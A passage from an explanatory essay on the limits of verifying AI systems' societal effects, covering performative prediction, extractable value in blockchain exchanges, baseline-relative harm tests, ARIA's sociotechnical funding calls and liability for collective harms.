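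Anagnostides and colleagues prove that when *ρ* is even slightly above one, finding a stable model to high precision is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Computer scientists doubt that any efficient method exists for finding one. The result holds even when the loss is quadratic and people respond linearly.

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) shows a similar boundary for statistical guarantees. The paper studies conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The goal is for this probability to hold at the stable point, after people have adapted. If *L* is one or more, no method can guarantee this for every such population unless it sometimes gives a set of every possible outcome, which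 is useless. If *L* is below one, the amount of data needed is proportional to 1/(1 − *L*)². A population with an *L* of 0.5 therefore requires four times as much data as one that doesn't react, and a population with an *L* of 0.9 requires a hundred times as much.

In their lending example, a bank gives loans to applicants above a certain credit score, and *L* is *λ* × *B*, where *λ* is how much getting a loan changes the chance of default and *B* is the greatest density of applicants at any score. Suppose *λ* is 0.3. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, *B* is 1 and *L* is 0.3, so the bank needs about twice as much data. If half of the applicants are spread evenly over a tenth of the range, *B* is 5 and *L* is 1.5, so the general guarantee no longer applies.

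This theory usually assumes that one company deploys one model, so its figures can mislead when many companies buy the same software. One bank among a hundred might measure an *L* of 0.008 because changing its own threshold hardly affects borrowers. If the supplier updates the software at all hundred banks at once and the effects add up, *L* is 0.8 and the guarantee needs 25 times as much data. *L* also has to be measured for real people, and similar measurements, of how drivers respond to electricity prices, have transferred poorly from one setting to another.

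Methods that avoid a limit on *L* give up something else. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that sudden jumps in behaviour are common in practice, and uses a mixture of models instead of a single one to obtain stability without limiting how people respond. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence them, but also shows that these predictions are often undesirable, as with the bus company's completely accurate final forecast of no passengers.

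### Searching for the most anyone could take

On a blockchain, people can do only what the code permits, so an engineer can search their options mechanically. Clockwork Finance, a framework that Kushal Babel and colleagues introduced in 2021, searches the possible sequences of transactions for the one that earns a trader the most. That amount is called the extractable value. The framework does not model what traders usually do, and its only assumption about people is that somebody will take an available profit.

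Suppose two automated exchanges each hold 100 ether. Exchange A also holds 20,000 Dai, and exchange B holds 24,200. Each sets its price so that the product of its two holdings stays constant, and neither charges a fee. A trader who starts and ends with Dai cannot profit from either exchange alone, because selling the ether back exactly reverses the purchase, so each exchange alone has an extractable value of zero. With both exchanges, the trader can buy about 4.76 ether from A for 1,000 Dai and sell it to B for 1,100. No other amount earns more, so the pair has an extractable value of 100 Dai.

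This trade does some good by bringing the two prices closer together. A lending contract that takes its price from a small exchange is more dangerous, because a trader could push down that price, trigger liquidations and buy the collateral cheaply. Babel and colleagues therefore call a contract composable if adding it to a system hardly increases the extractable value. They modelled two versions of the exchange Uniswap, its rival SushiSwap and the lending system MakerDAO, and found about $56 million of extractable value a month without programming any attack strategies in advance.

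A search of this kind could in principle have shown that a bidder who kept rivals out of MakerDAO's auctions could win ether for almost nothing, but not predicted the panic that put so much ether up for auction at once. The method also needs a complete list of possible moves. A blockchain's code provides one, but there is no such list for everything a landlord, a factory manager or a family buying a heater might do.

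### Harm compared with doing nothing

Ammann's idea of limiting harm relative to a world where the system does nothing seems to need less knowledge of society. This comparison was too lenient for home batteries, and it fails completely when harm begins only past a threshold.

Suppose a grid collapses if 600 or more of its 1,000 data centres disconnect together, and a fault makes all 1,000 disconnect. To judge one data centre, an engineer imagines that it had stayed connected. The other 999 would still have disconnected and the grid would still have collapsed, so that data centre's contribution is zero. The same reasoning applies to each of the others, so all 1,000 pass the test even though the grid collapsed because they disconnected together.

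Contributions can also build up over time. Suppose a regulator approves any AI system that removes at most 1% of the jobs in an industry, compared with not deploying it. The regulator measures each new system's job losses against a world that already contains the earlier systems.

| Approved systems | Jobs left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 61% |
| 100 | 37% |

The regulator could instead set a limit for the whole industry and divide it among the systems. If it accepts a loss of 10% of jobs and expects 50 systems, each may remove 0.2%. In principle this limits the total loss, but somebody has to predict the number of systems and then measure very small effects. Estimates of how much all industrial robots together reduced French manufacturing employment range from 1.2% to 4.1%, so nobody could tell whether a single system had kept to 0.2%.

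Another method is to compare the present with a world in which none of the systems is running. This would have revealed the problem with the data centres, since the grid stays up without them. But the comparison becomes less useful as people adapt to the systems. At first, the town with the batteries would have had an ordinary evening if they had done nothing. Five years later it would have had a power cut, so almost anything the batteries do looks like an improvement by comparison.

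### Choosing the limits

Somebody also has to decide whether losing 10% of an industry's jobs is acceptable. Under Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed safe AI, specifications should express society's own risk criteria, ideally settled by collective deliberation. In October 2024, ARIA offered £3.4 million for work on how to do this, in a call for proposals on sociotechnical integration. It has funded six teams, whose backgrounds include economics, law and philosophy.

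One tool mentioned in the call is the societal risk curve, which regulators use for nuclear power and aviation. It shows how often society will accept accidents of each size. An accident that kills a thousand people, for example, must be much rarer than one that kills ten. A similar curve could limit blackouts, but it would suit unemployment less well, because job losses from automation are often an expected result of a purchase rather than a rare accident.

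The call also asks for ways to reach a bargain when people's goals conflict. Suppose an automated system saves 100,000 households £20 a year each, or £2 million in total, and costs 100 workers £15,000 a year each, or £1.5 million. The system would pass a test that adds up gains and losses, and probably a referendum too, but it would fail a rule that nobody may lose more than £1,000. The call suggests insurance for particular industries or occupations as one way to deal with unemployment. A scheme that collected £15 a year from each household could repay the workers in full and leave every household £5 better off. Households would have little reason to join voluntarily, though, so payment would have to be compulsory.

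Ammann's thesis keeps these aims and adds a broader one, called stewardship. Stewardship covers whether institutions can absorb the technology without losing the channels through which people now keep them in line with human interests, a concern also raised in the gradual disempowerment argument, which Ammann co-wrote. It also covers how to share the benefits widely and reduce the harms instead of leaving them "as externalities", costs that fall on people outside a transaction.

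So far these are research questions with modest funding. ARIA's first call excluded work evaluating Safeguarded AI's effects on society. ARIA set aside a further £1 million for that work and expected to open a second call around late 2026, about a year before the programme ends. The two calls together make up about 7% of the programme's £59 million.

Private buyers have little reason to fill the gap. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that firms deploying unverified AI agents keep the profits while the whole economy shares the risk. It recommends making firms liable for rare but severe damage and treating the means of verification as a public good. A proof would remove some of the dangers the paper describes, but the buyer of a fully verified system still wouldn't pay for its effect on everyone else.

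In half an hour, the home battery buys 2.5 kWh for about 11 pence and raises the price by a hundredth of a penny per MWh. If the region uses 5,000 MW, other customers pay about 25 pence more in total, over twice what the battery's owner spends. But the generators receive that 25 pence, so society as a whole has not lost it. Economists treat such transfers differently from a blackout or a year of unemployment, in which the losses have no matching gain. A specification that banned price rises would favour buyers over sellers, and nobody can prove mathematically whether it should.

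Liability is also hard to apply when a thousand systems together cause a collapse and none made a difference alone. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that regulators should look for collective harms that exceed the sum of the individual ones, including harms from many models failing in the same way. They criticise the European Union's AI Act for tying systemic risk to the most advanced general-purpose models, which it identifies mainly by a threshold for the amount of computing used in training. The programs in batteries, inverters and stock planners would never reach that threshold, however many people installed them.
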